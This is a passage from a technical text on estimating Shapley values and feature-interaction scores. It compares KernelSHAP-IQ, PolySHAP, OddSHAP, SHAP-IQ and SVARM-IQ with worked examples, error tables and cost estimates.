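After conversion to k-SII, the inconsistent estimates converge to Faith-Shap scores. The unknowns in this regression are a polynomial's SII scores, while those in Faith-Shap's regression are its coefficients. Either set can be converted into the other, and the two regressions minimize the same error under the same constraints, so they find the same polynomial. In the running example at order 2, the regression's limit is 54 for the pair {1,2} and 18 for the other pairs, instead of 56 and 20. Adding half of player 1's pair scores to its Faith-Shap score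 of −18 gives −18 + (54 + 18 + 18)/2 = 27, the correct Shapley value.

In 2024, there was only empirical evidence that the player scores were correct. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco later explained why in *PolySHAP*. They proved that the polynomial that best fits the game under the Shapley kernel has the same Shapley values as the game, whichever groups of players the polynomial includes.

The size of the error in the pair scores depends on the game. In a group of three players with coefficient c, each pair gets the same share of c under SII as under Faith-Shap. In a group of four, the shares are c/3 under SII and 0.3c under Faith-Shap, and in a group of ten they are about 0.11c and 0.05c. The single regression therefore estimates pairwise SII well when large groups contribute little. It also avoids a second regression that depends heavily on a few extreme coalitions, which may help explain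 its accuracy at small budgets.

### k-additive SHAP

Fitting SII scores in one regression predates KernelSHAP-IQ, although it was first used to estimate Shapley values. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) proposed k-additive SHAP in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. A game is k-additive if all its interactions involve at most k players. The method fits such a game to the sampled values of v, with the game's SII scores as the unknowns, and reports the single-player scores as estimates of the Shapley values. The same fit gives the pair scores without extra computation. The model is motivated by the Choquet integral, a way of combining inputs that interact, but for coalitions the integral reduces to the value of the fitted game.

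The method differs from the single regression above mainly in its weights. It draws coalitions without replacement from KernelSHAP's distribution, then gives the empty and full coalitions a weight of one million and every other sampled coalition a weight of 1. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch point out that this does not guarantee exact Shapley values even when the sample includes every coalition.

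The experiments compared orders 2 and 3 with KernelSHAP on a diabetes dataset with 10 features and a wine-quality dataset with 11, using a neural network and a random forest for each. Order 3 approached the exact Shapley values faster than KernelSHAP in all four cases. Order 2 beat KernelSHAP at small budgets, but its error then rose as the sample grew. On the wine data, order 3's error also rose slightly at large budgets but stayed very low.

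Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch suggest that order 2 is not flexible enough to fit the data. The weights are a more likely cause, since even an additive model fitted with the Shapley kernel gives exact Shapley values. In a small sample, coalitions appear roughly in proportion to the kernel, so an unweighted regression behaves like a kernel-weighted one. Once the sample contains nearly all coalitions, the unweighted regression gives them equal weight and no longer approximates the kernel-weighted one.

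For order 2, the pair terms in that problem's model are equal for a coalition and its complement, so they don't affect the player scores when every coalition is included. The player scores are therefore those of the efficient additive fit with uniform weights, which are the Banzhaf values plus an equal share of the undistributed amount. In the running example, these happen to equal the Shapley values. But in the game worth 60 whenever players 1, 2 and 3 are present, they are 18.75 for each of those three players and 3.75 for player 4, while the Shapley values are 20 and 0.

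In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025) replaced the unit weights with the Shapley kernel and proved that the player scores then equal the Shapley values for orders 1, 2 and 3 when the regression includes all coalitions. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco extended the proof to every order. Both proofs cover only the player scores, and the pair scores do not equal the SII in general.

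### Accuracy in experiments

Fumagalli and colleagues compared both versions of KernelSHAP-IQ with three sampling methods: permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. Permutation sampling averages discrete derivatives along random orderings of the players, while SVARM-IQ keeps separate averages of v for each coalition size and each overlap with the group. They measured the mean squared error and the precision at ten, the share of the ten strongest interactions that a method identifies correctly.

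| Setting | Players | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, neural network | 8 | Both versions well ahead of the samplers |
| Bike rentals, boosted trees | 12 | Both versions well ahead of the samplers |
| Movie reviews, DistilBERT | 14 | KernelSHAP-IQ ties with SVARM-IQ on pairs and leads slightly on players and triples |
| Photographs, ResNet18 | 14 | KernelSHAP-IQ best, single regression far from the exact scores |
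| Census income, random forest | 14 | KernelSHAP-IQ best |
| Photographs, vision transformer | 16 | SVARM-IQ best on pairs, both versions ahead on players and triples |
| Synthetic games | 20 and 40 | Both versions well ahead of the samplers |

For two of the settings, the paper also reports how many evaluations of v each method needed to reach a given mean squared error, averaged over ten runs.

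| Task and target error | KernelSHAP-IQ | Single regression | SVARM-IQ | SHAP-IQ | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 0.002 | 75 | 50 | 130 | 180 | 195 |
| House prices, 0.001 | 85 | 70 | 170 | 240 | 600 |
| Movie reviews, 0.001 | 2,800 | Not reached | 2,800 | 5,500 | Over 16,384 |
| Movie reviews, 0.0005 | 4,000 | Not reached | 4,000 | 7,200 | Over 16,384 |

The single regression was the fastest on house prices, but on movie reviews it never came close enough to SII to reach either target. Computation outside v hardly affected the comparison on the reviews. With 2,800 evaluations, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ both took about 36 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the language model.

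These budgets are large relative to the games. A game with 8 features has 256 coalitions, so 85 evaluations cover a third of them. A game with 14 words has 16,384, so 4,000 evaluations cover about a quarter. For games this small, a user could often evaluate every coalition and compute SII exactly.

The only evidence for larger games comes from the synthetic ones, each a sum of 50 terms for random groups of at most four players. Such games suit a low-order regression and make the bias of the single regression hard to detect. For pairs, that bias is zero for groups of up to three players and only a thirtieth of the coefficient for groups of four. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the bias had not yet shown up in these tests. The results with 40 players are therefore weak evidence of how either version would perform on a real model with 40 features and larger interactions.

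### Errors that pass from one order to the next

Each regression in KernelSHAP-IQ starts from the residuals of the previous ones, so poor low-order estimates make the higher-order estimates worse. Fumagalli and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that it can make interpretations of higher-order scores unreliable.

The problem comes entirely from sampling. An additive game has no interactions, so subtracting the wrong additive fit from v does not change v's pairwise SII scores. If the second regression included every coalition, it would therefore give the right answer for any player scores that add up to v(N). Suppose we replace the Shapley values in the running example with equal shares of 19.5. The residuals of {1,2} and {3,4} change from −30 and −30 to −21 and −39, but their mean is still −30, and the means in the other rows of the table also stay the same. But if the sample includes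 {1,2} and not {3,4}, the regression uses only the −21, and the error in the player scores becomes noise in the pair scores.

Sampling every coalition together with its complement would remove this noise from the pair scores, because the errors in the two residuals are equal and opposite. The published algorithm does not pair its random draws. Pairing would help less at order 3, where it would cancel the errors that come from the pair scores but not those that come from the player scores, because the correction for a triple also changes sign between a coalition and its complement.

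A small budget makes these problems worse. The order-k regression has a column for every group of k players, so 40 players give 780 columns for pairs and 9,880 for triples. It needs at least as many sampled coalitions as columns to determine the scores. Thies and colleagues consider the budgets that KernelSHAP-IQ requires impractical. In their comparison across 54 datasets, KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate earlier method at large budgets, but their tree-based ProxySHAP achieved lower errors.

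## Using interaction terms to estimate Shapley values better

Interaction terms are useful even to someone who wants only one score per feature. KernelSHAP's sampling error comes from the part of v that its additive function cannot fit. Adding interaction terms to the regression leaves less of v unfitted, so it can give more accurate Shapley estimates from the same evaluations.

### PolySHAP

PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, adds a column to KernelSHAP's regression for each group in any chosen collection $\mathcal I$. With v(∅) = 0 and coalitions drawn from a distribution D, it solves

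$$\min_E\ \sum_{\text{sampled }S}\frac{\mu(|S|)}{D(S)}\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}E(\{i\})-\sum_{T\in\mathcal I,\ T\subseteq S}E(T)\Big)^2$$

subject to the coefficients adding up to v(N). It then divides each group's coefficient equally among the members:

$$\hat\phi_i=E(\{i\})+\sum_{T\in\mathcal I,\ i\in T}\frac{E(T)}{|T|}.$$

When the regression includes every coalition, this gives the exact Shapley values for any choice of $\mathcal I$. If $\mathcal I$ contains all pairs, the coefficients are the order-2 Faith-Shap scores, which we combined earlier to get the correct value of 27 for player 1 of the running example. If {1,2} is the only extra column, the best fit assigns −21, −27, 15 and 15 to the four players and 96 to the pair. Player 1's score is still −21 + 96/2 = 27, and the other players' scores are 21, 15 and 15.

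The proof uses the fact that KernelSHAP's full regression projects v onto the additive functions, which are a subset of the polynomials. Projecting v onto the polynomials first and then onto the additive functions gives the same result. The polynomial therefore has the same best additive fit as the game, and so the same Shapley values. A fitted tree ensemble is not such a projection, so Regression MSR needs a correction that PolySHAP does not.

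### What the extra columns gain and cost

When the regression uses only a sample of coalitions, the choice of columns does affect the estimates. The table gives mean squared errors for unpaired sampling, with one budget per game. Order 1 is KernelSHAP with leverage-score sampling.

| Game | Players | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 8 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
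| Vision transformer | 9 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Census income | 14 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Real estate | 15 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Health survey | 79 | 0.012 | 0.24 | | |

Adding pair terms lowered the error in every game except the health survey, by a factor of 2 to 17. Adding triple terms helped much more in the tabular games, where the explained models are random forests, than in the two games with neural networks.

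Errors can be large when the budget is only slightly larger than the number of columns. With 79 players, order 2 has 3,160 columns, and with a budget of 3,174 evaluations its error was 20 times KernelSHAP's. Including only half of the pairs reduced the error to 0.005, less than half of KernelSHAP's. The poor order-4 result for DistilBERT, with 1,470 columns, probably has the same cause.

Solving a regression with d columns takes time proportional to $md^2+d^3$. For a vision transformer with 16 image patches, running the model took so long that the regression time made no practical difference. It mattered for tree models, whose predictions take almost no time.

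### Why paired sampling makes pair terms unnecessary

When Fumagalli, Witter and Musco repeated the comparison with paired sampling, order 2 no longer improved on KernelSHAP. They proved that the two methods return identical Shapley estimates from the same paired sample if the sample contains enough distinct coalitions to determine all the pair coefficients. KernelSHAP gets these estimates without fitting any pair terms, and it can also run on samples far too small for order 2.

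*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* gives the clearest explanation. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we replace a coalition by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}2.$$

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The Shapley weights satisfy $p_{s-1}=p_{n-s}$, so a coalition and its complement enter the formula with equal and opposite weights:

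$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}p_{|S|-1}\big[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\big].$$

Now let $x_i$ be 1 if player i is present and 0 if not, and set $z_i=x_i-\tfrac12$, which changes sign under complement. A pair's column is

$$x_ix_j=z_iz_j+\tfrac12z_i+\tfrac12z_j+\tfrac14.$$

The additive model already contains the terms in $z_i$ and $z_j$, so a pair term adds only the function $z_iz_j$, which is even. In a paired sample, the product of an odd function and an even one sums to zero over each pair of coalitions, so the regression splits into two separate fits. Pair terms improve only the even fit, so they don't change the Shapley estimates, which come from the odd fit alone.

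In the running example, KernelSHAP's best additive fit has a weighted squared error of 5,031, of which 450 is in the odd part and 4,581 in the even part. Adding all the pairwise interaction terms reduces the even error to 45 but leaves the odd error at 450, for a total of 495.

The same argument applies at higher orders. Going from triples to groups of four adds only even functions, so with pairing, orders 3 and 4 give the same Shapley estimates. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco had observed this and conjectured that every odd order gives the same estimates as the next even order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture.

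An important special case came first. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for games with no interactions beyond pairs. Any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions and their complements are enough. In such a game with v(∅) = 0,

$$\tfrac12\big[v(S)+v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\big]=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i .$$

Without its four-player term, the running example has v({1}) = −6, v(N) = 18 and v({2,3,4}) = −12. The formula gives (−6 + 18 + 12)/2 = 12, which is player 1's Shapley value when that term is removed. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that one ordering of the players and its reverse give exact values in these games, which the manual for Lundberg's SHAP software had stated without proof.

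### When pairing is worth its evaluations

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that pairing never raises KernelSHAP's variance in large samples. But they compare equal numbers of pairs and single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations. With the same budget of m evaluations for both versions, their formulas imply that the unpaired variance is roughly proportional to (odd error + even error)/m, and the paired variance to 2 × (odd error)/m. Pairing therefore helps when the additive fit has a larger even error than odd error. In the running example, the comparison is 5,031 against 900, which strongly favors pairing.

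By the same reasoning, an unpaired order-2 regression can do better still if the budget easily covers its columns. It removes most of the even error and uses m independent coalitions instead of m/2 pairs, so its variance could be as little as half that of paired KernelSHAP. In Fumagalli, Witter and Musco's results, the unpaired order-2 error was about half the paired KernelSHAP error on DistilBERT and real estate, which fits this estimate. But paired KernelSHAP was more than three times as accurate on house prices and about 90 times as accurate on the health survey, because order 2 had too many columns for the budget in those games.

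For paired samples, the first useful extra terms are the triples.

| Game | Orders 1 and 2, paired | Orders 3 and 4, paired | Regression MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vision transformer | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Census income | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| DistilBERT (text) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

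On real estate, triples reduced the error about 1,900-fold. Including only half of the triples reduced the error fivefold, so leaving out the wrong ones can lose most of the gain. On the two neural networks, triples helped little, and Regression MSR was about twice as accurate as order 3.

### OddSHAP, which selects the odd terms

A game with 30 players has 4,060 triples and 142,506 groups of five, so a regression can include only a few of the odd terms. OddSHAP, the method introduced in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, uses a tree model to choose them. It describes the game with Fourier terms, each of which is entirely odd or entirely even:

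$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}.$$

The term is odd exactly when T has an odd number of players. If $\beta_T$ is its coefficient, then

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ |T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

In the running example, player 1's own coefficient is −9.75 and each triple's is −3.75. Player 1's own term contributes 19.5 to its Shapley value, and each of the three triples that include player 1 contributes 2.5, for a total of 27. The Banzhaf value is 19.5, so the triples account for the entire difference between the two values.

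The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample m coalitions in complementary pairs, with every size equally likely.
2. Fit boosted trees to the sampled values, and use the ProxySPEX method to extract the odd terms with the largest coefficients.
3. Fit these terms and all the single-player terms to the odd part of v, subject to efficiency, and compute the Shapley values from the coefficients.

By default, the regression has one term for every ten evaluations. Each pair of coalitions supplies one row, so there are five rows per term. If m is below 10n, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees. Otherwise, for the same reason as PolySHAP, it is consistent whichever terms the trees select, so a poor selection reduces accuracy only while the sample is incomplete.

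The next table compares the methods at roughly 100n evaluations, on the benchmark used earlier to show that Regression MSR's correction helps. The last two columns give each method's mean squared error divided by OddSHAP's.

| Game | Players | OddSHAP error | PolySHAP, order 3 | Regression MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Real estate | 15 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6 | 25 |
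| Vision transformer | 16 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 | 71 |
| Synthetic, IL60 | 60 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | | 6 |
| Synthetic, CG60 | 60 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | | 12 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | | 4 |
| Crime | 101 | 0.13 | | 4 |

OddSHAP beat Regression MSR in the six games that explain tree models, while Regression MSR was slightly better in the two that explain neural networks. The evidence for OddSHAP is strong for tabular data with tree models, but neural networks with many features remain untested. PolySHAP's result on breast cancer is hard to interpret because a full order-3 regression would have 4,525 columns and the budget was only 2,281.

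With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 selected terms, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, which fits only the single-player terms. Adding too many terms made the estimates worse. The number of terms grows with the budget, so the regression time grows with the cube of m, and the paper recommends capping the number of terms for large budgets.

A competing method based on fractional factorial designs, which evaluates a fixed list of coalitions, also uses the fact that even terms cancel. It assumes no interactions among five or more players. Its error was about one-seventh of OddSHAP's on breast cancer but 35 times higher on DistilBERT, where large groups contribute more.

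### What follows for Banzhaf values

The same argument should apply to Kernel Banzhaf, although this is an inference not stated in any of these papers. Banzhaf weights are equal for all coalitions, so they satisfy $p_{s-1}=p_{n-s}$, and the even part of v again has no effect on the scores. Paired Kernel Banzhaf should therefore give the same estimates as a paired, uniformly weighted regression that includes every pairwise interaction term, provided that the sample determines all the coefficients. The error bounds of Liu and colleagues do not explain why pairing helps, because they are almost the same with and without it.

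Triples could still help, but only by absorbing variation that otherwise becomes sampling noise. They would not enter the score directly, because a player's Banzhaf value is −2 times the coefficient of that player's own Fourier term. In the running example, the four triples account for all the error that remains in the additive Banzhaf fit after pairing. A version of OddSHAP with uniform weights would be easy to build, but neither Liu and colleagues nor the OddSHAP paper tests one.

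The argument extends to any semivalue with symmetric weights, such as Beta(2,2), but not to weighted Banzhaf values with w other than 1/2. At w = 3/4, player 1's score is 46.3, but an estimator that kept only the odd part of the game would converge to 25.1.

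## How the cost grows with features and interaction order

Paired sampling lets a regression for Shapley values leave out pair terms, but a regression for pair scores has to include them. That regression needs enough evaluations of v to determine all the scores, and solving it takes time and memory. Sampling methods avoid the regression, but they need enough evaluations to average out their noise.

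### The number of scores

An explanation of order k has one score for every group of one to k players.

| Players | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 166,667,500 |

A regression needs at least as many evaluated coalitions as coefficients, unless most scores are assumed to be zero. Using only the minimum works badly, as PolySHAP's order-2 result on the health survey showed. Tsai and colleagues' lasso regressions reached their target error with six to seven evaluations per coefficient, and OddSHAP uses ten by default. The calculations below use ten, a reasonable rule of thumb.

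### Solving the regression

Least squares with m rows and d columns takes about $md^2$ multiplications. Since d grows as $n^k$, the time grows as $mn^{2k}$, the rate Thies and colleagues give. The table assumes ten rows per column and a processor that performs 100 billion multiplications per second. The memory figures are for storing the d-by-d matrix $X^\top X$ in standard eight-byte numbers.

| Players | Order | Multiplications | Time | Memory |
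|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 9 × 10⁷ | 1 millisecond | 0.4 MB |
| 20 | 3 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.25 seconds | 15 MB |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 13 seconds | 0.2 GB |
| 100 | 3 | 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 days | 222 GB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 145 days | 2 TB |

How much this matters depends on how long v takes to evaluate. Each additional row requires $d^2$ multiplications, which take 0.26 milliseconds for 100 players at order 2 and 0.28 seconds at order 3. If one evaluation takes 10 milliseconds, roughly what DistilBERT needed in the KernelSHAP-IQ tests, the regression adds about 3% to the time per row at order 2, but at order 3 it takes 28 times as long as the evaluation.

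### Permutation sampling

The oldest way to avoid the regression is to average discrete derivatives along random orderings of the players. For SII, an ordering gives a derivative for each group whose members are adjacent, evaluated at the coalition of players who come before the group. In the running example, the ordering 3, 1, 2, 4 gives 0 for the pair {1,3}, 36 for {1,2} and 60 for {2,4}, but no information about the other three pairs.

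With n players, an ordering updates n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and takes about 2n evaluations, even if the algorithm reuses values where possible. Each pair therefore gets one new derivative per $n^2$ evaluations on average, which is 400 evaluations for 20 players and 10,000 for 100. For triples among 100 players, one new derivative per triple takes about 660,000 evaluations.

The version for Shapley-Taylor scores gets a derivative for every group from each ordering, but the derivative for a group of size k combines $2^k$ values of v, most of which have not already been computed.

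### SHAP-IQ, which uses every evaluation for every group

Fumagalli and colleagues built SHAP-IQ on a formula that writes each score as a sum over all coalitions:

$$\text{score}(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|T|-|S\cap T|}\;p_{|S|-|S\cap T|}\,\big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $p_s$ is the index's weight on a discrete derivative at a coalition of size s. The value v(S) is the same for every group T, and only its sign and weight change. In the running example, v({1,3}) enters the SII score of {1,2} with weight −1/6 and the score of {1,3} with weight 1/3.

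SHAP-IQ evaluates all the smallest and largest coalitions, samples the rest, and divides each sampled term by its sampling probability. This makes the estimate unbiased, and the spread of the sampled terms gives an error bar for each score. SHAP-IQ can also estimate the scores of a few chosen groups without estimating the others, and its k-SII and Shapley-Taylor estimates satisfy efficiency exactly. Each evaluation requires one small update per score, so the computation grows as $mn^k$ instead of $mn^{2k}$.

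### How the noise grows

SHAP-IQ is MSR extended to groups, so its variance depends on the size of v. Thies and colleagues show that the variance of the MSR estimate from m independent draws is at most

$$\frac{\max_S v(S)^2}{m}\,\Gamma,\qquad \Gamma=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\frac{p_{|S|-|S\cap T|}^2}{D(S)},$$

where D is the sampling distribution. If every coalition size is equally likely, Γ for SII grows as log n for single players and as $n^{k-1}$ for groups of k ≥ 2 players. For the Banzhaf interaction index, it grows as $4^k\sqrt n$. The next table gives exact values of Γ, worked out from their formulas.

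| Players | Order | SII, sizes equally likely | Banzhaf, sizes equally likely | Banzhaf, coalitions equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 58 | 42 | 16 |
| 20 | 3 | 395 | 168 | 64 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.5 | 22.8 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 223 | 91 | 16 |
| 100 | 3 | 5,770 | 364 | 64 |

If v lies between −1 and 1 and there are 100 players, guaranteeing a mean squared error of 0.001 takes about 10,500 evaluations for Shapley values, 223,000 for pairwise SII and 5.8 million for three-way SII.

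Much of the growth comes from two coalitions, the group T itself and everyone except T. With 100 players, about one draw in 500,000 picks the coalition {1,2}, and the estimator then multiplies v({1,2}) by 5,050 in that pair's score. These two coalitions account for nearly half of the 223. Evaluating every coalition that contains or omits exactly two players would remove their noise, but it would take 9,900 evaluations.

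Without further assumptions about v, the growth rate for SII cannot be improved. Thies and colleagues prove this with a game that is 1 for every coalition, where all scores are zero but the estimates have variance Γ/m. Subtracting v(∅), as SHAP-IQ does, makes the estimates exact for that game. But the subtraction doesn't help with a game that is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for all others, where the variance is almost the same.

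For Banzhaf scores, Thies and colleagues compare only the leading terms and conclude that the slower growth becomes an advantage for pairs above 256 players. But by their exact formulas, the Banzhaf index already has the smaller Γ with four players. Sampling coalitions uniformly is better still, because Γ is then $4^k$ for any number of players.

That constant does not get around the growing number of scores. The squared Banzhaf scores of all pairs add up to at most 16 times the average of v², so with more players the typical score has to shrink while the noise stays the same. The total squared error, relative to the total of the squared scores, is therefore at least (number of pairs − 1)/m. With 100 players and 4,950 evaluations, the errors are at least about as large as the scores. A relative squared error of 1% takes at least 495,000 evaluations, about ten times as many as the regression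 in the earlier table used. Sampling, like the regression, therefore needs at least as many evaluations as there are scores, but it cannot remove the part of v that a polynomial can fit, as the regression does.

### SVARM-IQ, which averages within strata

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, reduced the noise by sorting coalitions into strata. For a group T, a stratum contains all coalitions of the same size that include the same members of T. SVARM-IQ keeps the average of v in each stratum and combines the averages:

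$$\widehat{\text{score}}(T)=\sum_{s=0}^{n-|T|}\binom{n-|T|}{s}p_s\sum_{W\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|W|}\,\bar v_{T}(W,s),$$

where $\bar v_T(W,s)$ is the average over sampled coalitions made up of W and s players from outside T. Every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum of each group, so one evaluation still updates every score. OFA's averages for single players are the special case of order 1, and as in OFA, the same averages serve for any index with known weights.

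The noise now comes only from differences in v between coalitions in the same stratum. For the pair {1,2} of the running example there are 12 strata, and v is constant in each. For example, the stratum with player 1, without player 2 and with one other player contains {1,3} and {1,4}, both worth −6. The estimate for this pair is therefore exact once the sample contains a coalition from every stratum. That is not enough for the pair {1,3}, because the coalitions {2} and {4} are in the same stratum but are worth −12 and 0.

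Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of a pairwise SII estimate is at most 2/B times the sum of the variances within its strata, where B is the budget left for sampling. The proof covers a version of the algorithm that first uses one evaluation on each stratum it has not already covered. This step could take 12,920 evaluations with 20 players and nearly two million with 100. The version they tested skips this step, so the guarantee does not apply to it directly.

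Memory is another limit. There are $2^k\binom nk(n-k+1)$ strata for groups of size $k$. That is 14,440 for pairs among 20 players, about two million for pairs among 100, and 127 million for triples among 100. For pairs among 1,000 players there are two billion, and storing an average and a count for each takes about 32 GB.

### Measured accuracy

The papers that introduced SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ ranked the methods' accuracy for SII in the same order as the KernelSHAP-IQ tests on movie reviews, with SVARM-IQ first and permutation sampling last. For k-SII scores up to order 4, Fumagalli and colleagues got better estimates when they dropped the sampled part of SHAP-IQ and kept only the small and large coalitions that it evaluates exactly. This fits the variance analysis. Dropping the sampled part biases the estimates, but that part evidently added more noise than information.

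Kolpaczki and colleagues divided one photograph into 16 patches and compared scores estimated from 5,000 evaluations with the exact scores, which took 65,536 evaluations. By eye, the SVARM-IQ scores were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, while those from permutation sampling were visibly wrong. For Faith-Shap, where a regression was available, it had lower error than SVARM-IQ.

These games are small and come from one kind of application. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader comparison of 14 estimators on 100 games, including feature attribution, data valuation and the selection of models for an ensemble. No estimator was best for every task. Regression methods, including KernelSHAP-IQ, were best at explaining single predictions and their uncertainty. SVARM-IQ and its single-player version were best for data valuation and ensemble selection.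 Permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ ranked in the middle.

Muschalik and colleagues attribute the difference to coalition size. A model trained on more data is usually more accurate, so in data valuation much of the variation in v is between coalitions of different sizes, and stratifying by size removes it. Accuracy also tends to rise quickly at first and then level off, and a curve of that shape has high-order Möbius coefficients, which a low-order polynomial cannot fit. The benchmark's data-valuation games did have larger high-order coefficients than its feature-attribution games.

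The benchmark provides little evidence of how accuracy changes with n. Its precomputed games have at most 16 players, and its larger games are tree models or synthetic games, because exact scores for other games that size take too much computation.

### What the shapiq library offers

The software behind this benchmark is an open-source Python library, also called shapiq. In 2024 it had seven estimators for interactions and seven for Shapley values, and it could compute 18 indices and related quantities exactly for small games. According to PyPI's *shapiq* page, version 1.8.0, released on October 20, 2026, includes PolySHAP, Leverage SHAP, OddSHAP and Regression MSR, as well as the tree-based ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP. The page recommends Leverage SHAP as a direct replacement for KernelSHAP.

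For tree models, the library computes exact scores directly from the trees, so none of the costs above apply. An algorithm added in August 2026 computes order-4 interactions in milliseconds. It also fixes a numerical instability that began when a path through a tree used about 28 different features.

Version 1.8.0 moved the games and the benchmark into separate sub-packages, which download their datasets on first use. It also corrected a bias in the cross-fitted versions of Regression MSR and ProxySHAP, so cross-fitted results from version 1.7.0 are worth recomputing.

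### When a full regression is practical

The table gives the largest number of players that each budget allows. The figures for the regressions are based on ten evaluations per score. The second column is for evaluating every coalition, which makes estimation unnecessary.

| Budget | Every coalition | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 44 | 18 | 12 |
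| 100,000 | 16 | 140 | 39 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 446 | 84 | 39 |

With 1,000 evaluations, regressions of order 3 and 4 are pointless, because exact computation can handle more features than they can. The library's introductory example, for instance, computes order-4 scores for a model with 8 features and a budget of 256 evaluations, which covers every coalition, so the result is exact.

Up to 100,000 evaluations, the budget is the main constraint, because the largest regression in that row takes about 100 seconds and 0.8 GB to solve. At a million evaluations, solving takes about 28 hours and 80 GB, so it becomes a serious constraint too.

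Order 2 is therefore practical for most tabular datasets if v is quick to evaluate, and order 3 for a few dozen features. These low orders are still useful, because Muschalik and colleagues found that just adding pairs to single-player scores considerably improved the fit to v in real applications. For 1,000 features, even order 2 would take about five million evaluations, so an estimator has to leave out most of the polynomial's terms.

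## Sparse and tree-based models in place of the full polynomial

Leaving out most of the polynomial's terms does little harm if their coefficients are close to zero, but finding the terms that matter without fitting every candidate is difficult. SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP all assume that a few interactions account for most of v, and each fits a model that can identify those interactions from a sample.

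### The Fourier form of a game

SPEX and ProxySPEX use the same Fourier terms as OddSHAP. Any game can be written as

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\beta_T\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|},\qquad \beta_T=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

Each coefficient is a rescaled Banzhaf interaction score, because BII(T) = $(-2)^{|T|}\beta_T$. In the running example, the coefficient of {1,2} is 12.75, so the pair's Banzhaf interaction score is 4 × 12.75 = 51.

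Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that an earlier algorithm, which searched for large Möbius coefficients instead, failed in practice because it amplified noise. The Möbius coefficient of a group of five is a signed sum of 32 values of v, so their errors add up, while a Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, which reduces the error.

The Fourier form usually needs more terms, because a Möbius coefficient for a group of g players contributes equally, apart from sign, to the Fourier coefficients of all $2^g$ subgroups. The running example has four nonzero Möbius coefficients, but all 16 of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero. In a game with hundreds of players, 16 would still be a tiny fraction of the coefficients.

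### SPEX, which decodes the large terms

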